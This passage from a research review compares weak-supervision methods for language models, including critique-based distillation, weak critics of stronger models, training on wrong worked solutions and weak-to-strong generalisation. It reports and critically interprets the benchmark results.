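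Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks and three runs, the 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 54.7 with CriticOPD and 50.1 with ordinary OPD, while a 0.6-billion-parameter student scored 38.9 and 34.8. On problems from outside the training set, the larger student recovered from its predecessor's wrong beginnings 2.3 percentage points more often than a student trained with ordinary OPD, but did no better from correct beginnings. So the training seems to have taught it a little about correcting errors.

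A further experiment, with one run per variant, changed what the student saw before rewriting.

| What the student saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No rewriting (ordinary OPD) | 50.2 |
| Critique and correct answer | 54.6 |
| Critique only | 53.7 |
| "Your solution contains errors", with no details | 53.1 |
| Correct answer only | 48.7 |

Giving the answer without the critique did harm, probably because the student learned to state the given answer without a corrected derivation. Surprisingly, the vague remark produced about two thirds of the full gain. Since the student still restarted after the last error on the teacher's list, the critique's value may come more from showing the student where to restart than from its advice.

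But the teacher had the reference answer whenever it looked for errors, even in the runs that hid the answer from the student. The researchers say this is what lets it critique problems it can't solve. Reference answers made up for judges' missing competence in the same way. The training results don't show how useful the critiques would be without the answer.

### Weak critics of stronger models

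If criticism takes less ability than solving, a weak model might usefully criticise a stronger one. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a strong model answer a question, a weaker one comment on the answer, and the strong one revise it. On graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and an instruction-following test (IFEval), a model with 3.8 billion parameters criticised one with 14 billion. On 60 AIME problems, Qwen3-1.7B criticised Qwen3-8B. The table shows the share of questions the strong model got right in one attempt and the share it got right at least once in 16 attempts.

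| Test | Alone, 1 attempt | With weak critic, 1 attempt | Alone, 16 attempts | With weak critic, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| IFEval | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 90.8 |
| AIME | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

The critic solved only 40% of the AIME problems itself, yet the stronger model's score rose, though only by two problems out of 60. The gain on GPQA in a single attempt was also small, about three questions. The gains over 16 attempts are larger, but they partly reflect how often the model changes its answer. GPQA questions have four options, so 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time.

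The clear gain is on IFEval, where many instructions, such as a word limit, are easy to check. But the comparison lacks a control in which the strong model revises its answer without a critique. When Jin and colleagues deliberately reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the single-attempt score on IFEval was still 68.3, well above 61.6. Much of the gain may therefore come from revising the answer, whatever the critique says. On GPQA, the same kind of misleading critique lowered the score over four attempts from 74.8 to 68.2.

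Jin and colleagues also trained the strong model on critiques, using only those that were relevant to the original answer and led the model to a correct revision. The average score on IFEval rose from 61.6 to 68.7. On 121 held-out science questions, the average score rose from 38.2 to 42.7 in the best of ten rounds but was back to 39.3 in the last. The researchers needed an answer key to select the good critiques, so the experiment doesn't show that weak criticism is enough when nobody has the answers. They also didn't separate the questions the critic could solve from those it couldn't.

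Criticism has helped more in long programming tasks. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters to comment on the work of six larger coding agents every five or ten steps. The critics learned from comments by the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6. They looked for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a failed command, and gave general advice without writing any code. On the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified, the best critic for each agent raised the share of issues that agent resolved by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points.

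Some of the improvement came from getting agents to finish and submit their work. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted in 36% of runs on its own and in 79% with the trained 4-billion-parameter critic, which also reminded it when time was short. But GPT-OSS-120B already submitted in 95% of runs, and the critic still raised its score from 20.4% to 34.8%. With the critic, it also changed a relevant file in 76% of cases, up from 57%. An untrained critic of the same size lowered its score to 16.8%, so the small model needed training to be a useful critic.

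Gandhi and colleagues also compared general advice with detailed instructions that could include code. When Claude Opus 4.6 itself was the critic, the agent Qwen3-32B resolved 40.6% of the issues with detailed instructions and 26.8% with general advice. But the agents were largely copying from the critic. In a sample of 50 issues, 23 of the submitted patches took more than 30% of their lines from it.

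For an 8-billion-parameter critic, general advice was slightly better, at 13.8% against 12.6% with one agent and 25.2% against 24.6% with another. These differences are too small to be sure of, but they are consistent with the idea that a critic that can solve the task helps most by giving away the solution, while one that can't helps by pointing out where the work has gone off course. Gandhi and colleagues don't report how many of the issues the small critics could resolve on their own, but it was probably very few.

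### Worked solutions with the wrong answer

A teacher can also write out full solutions for the student to imitate. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, tried this with teachers that were smaller than their students but, unlike the students, had already been trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step. Each teacher solved every training problem once, and the researchers trained separate students on all the solutions, only the correct ones, and only the wrong ones. The table gives average scores on four mathematics benchmarks and GPQA.

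| Student | Teacher | Teacher's score | Student before training | All solutions | Correct only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.5B | 30.9 | 30.7 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 43.8 |
| 14B | 7B | 50.5 | 35.9 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 50.3 |
| 32B | 14B | 54.7 | 38.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 55.9 |

Students trained only on wrong solutions improved by 13 to 17 points. The 7B student scored 43.8 with only the wrong solutions and 45.6 with the full set, although Yuan and colleagues write that the wrong solutions did better. Training on only the correct solutions gave the best result in every case, beating the full set by 5.2 points with the weakest of these teachers and by 1.1 with the strongest.

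One of their examples shows that a solution with a wrong answer can contain a correct argument. The problem asks for the last digit of the number of sequences of up to ten sets, each made of numbers from 1 to 10 and each containing the one before it. In a sequence of $n$ sets, every number either never appears or first appears in one of the $n$ sets, which makes $n+1$ choices. There are therefore $(n+1)^{10}$ sequences of length $n$, and the total is $2^{10} + 3^{10} + \dots + 11^{10}$. The teacher derived this sum but wrote that $5^{10}$ ends in 0 instead of 5, so it gave 0 as the answer when the correct answer is 5. Before training, the student allowed only three choices for each number, whatever the length of the sequence. After training on the teacher's solutions, it followed the teacher's argument and got the arithmetic right.

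The students mostly learned a way of working. The 7B student reached 71.2% on MATH, a set of school competition problems, when taught by the 1.5B teacher with the reasoning training, and 67.2% when taught by a 32B teacher without it. A student that already reasons at length would presumably gain much less from a weak teacher's solutions. Two of the three teachers in the table were also smaller than their students but scored well above them at the start.

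A weak enough teacher can make its student worse. Imitating all the solutions of a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, which solved 32% of the MATH problems, lowered a 7B student's score on MATH from 60.2% to 52.0%. Imitating only the correct solutions raised it to 69.2%. The scores come from new problems, so they don't show whether students learned to solve the problems their teachers got wrong.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

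The best-known experiments on students that outgrow their supervisors date from 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are, and used a weak model in place of the people. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

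$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student trained on weak labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the same student trained on correct labels 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only copied its supervisor would have a PGR of 0.

In almost every setting, the student did better than its supervisor. On 22 language-classification tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability typically recovered about half of the gap between that model's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. Students could recover more if training rewarded them for keeping their own confident predictions when these disagreed with the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

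Students recovered less on the other tasks. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing from the weakest supervisors and over 40% when the supervisor was only a little weaker than the student. In predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred, they usually recovered about 10%.

The students' predictions matched their supervisor's more often than the supervisor was right, so they must have copied some of its mistakes. On the preference task, students much stronger than their supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before completing one pass through the examples. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on that task and by 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

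Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones, although they should be able to fit arbitrary labels more easily. Burns and colleagues think the teacher mostly brings out abilities the strong student already has. Their results are therefore encouraging for a weak teacher with a strong student, but not for the more usual case, in which the student is less capable than the teacher and has few such abilities to bring out. They also warn that future models may be better at predicting human errors than these students were at predicting a small model's, and so may copy more of them.

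### Why steps and objections are worth more than verdicts

Much of a failed solution can be usable. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the teacher gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The teacher then reaches the correct answer in only 35% of attempts, but the failed attempts still average 8.5 correct steps. Worked solutions and token probabilities can keep much of that value because they pass on the steps, while final answers and verdicts based on comparing final answers keep none of it.

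A judge can reject a solution for a good reason by finding one bad step, which the student or a checker can then examine. To approve the solution, the judge has to be sure that there is no bad step. Weak judges do badly at this, as when Madiraju's small models passed most solutions that were missing a calculation. A teacher's specific objection on a problem it can't solve may therefore deserve attention even when its approval does not.

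The evidence is least favorable to final verdicts. Without reference answers, the judges in the study by Krumdick and colleagues agreed with experts barely more often than chance on questions the judges themselves had failed. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, supervision was also least effective on the preference task, the one closest to judging answers. Burns and colleagues suggest, however, that this task may just be less familiar to language models. The main exception is proofs, where gpt-oss-120b gave informative verdicts on problems it almost never solved.

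Among the other forms of supervision, sound structure has the most direct evidence of a benefit, since students gained from solutions that were all wrong. The evidence for partial steps is the small advantage of reduced weights on problems the teacher had failed once. Error-spotting looks the most promising, but nobody seems to have measured it without an answer key on problems the critic has failed many times.
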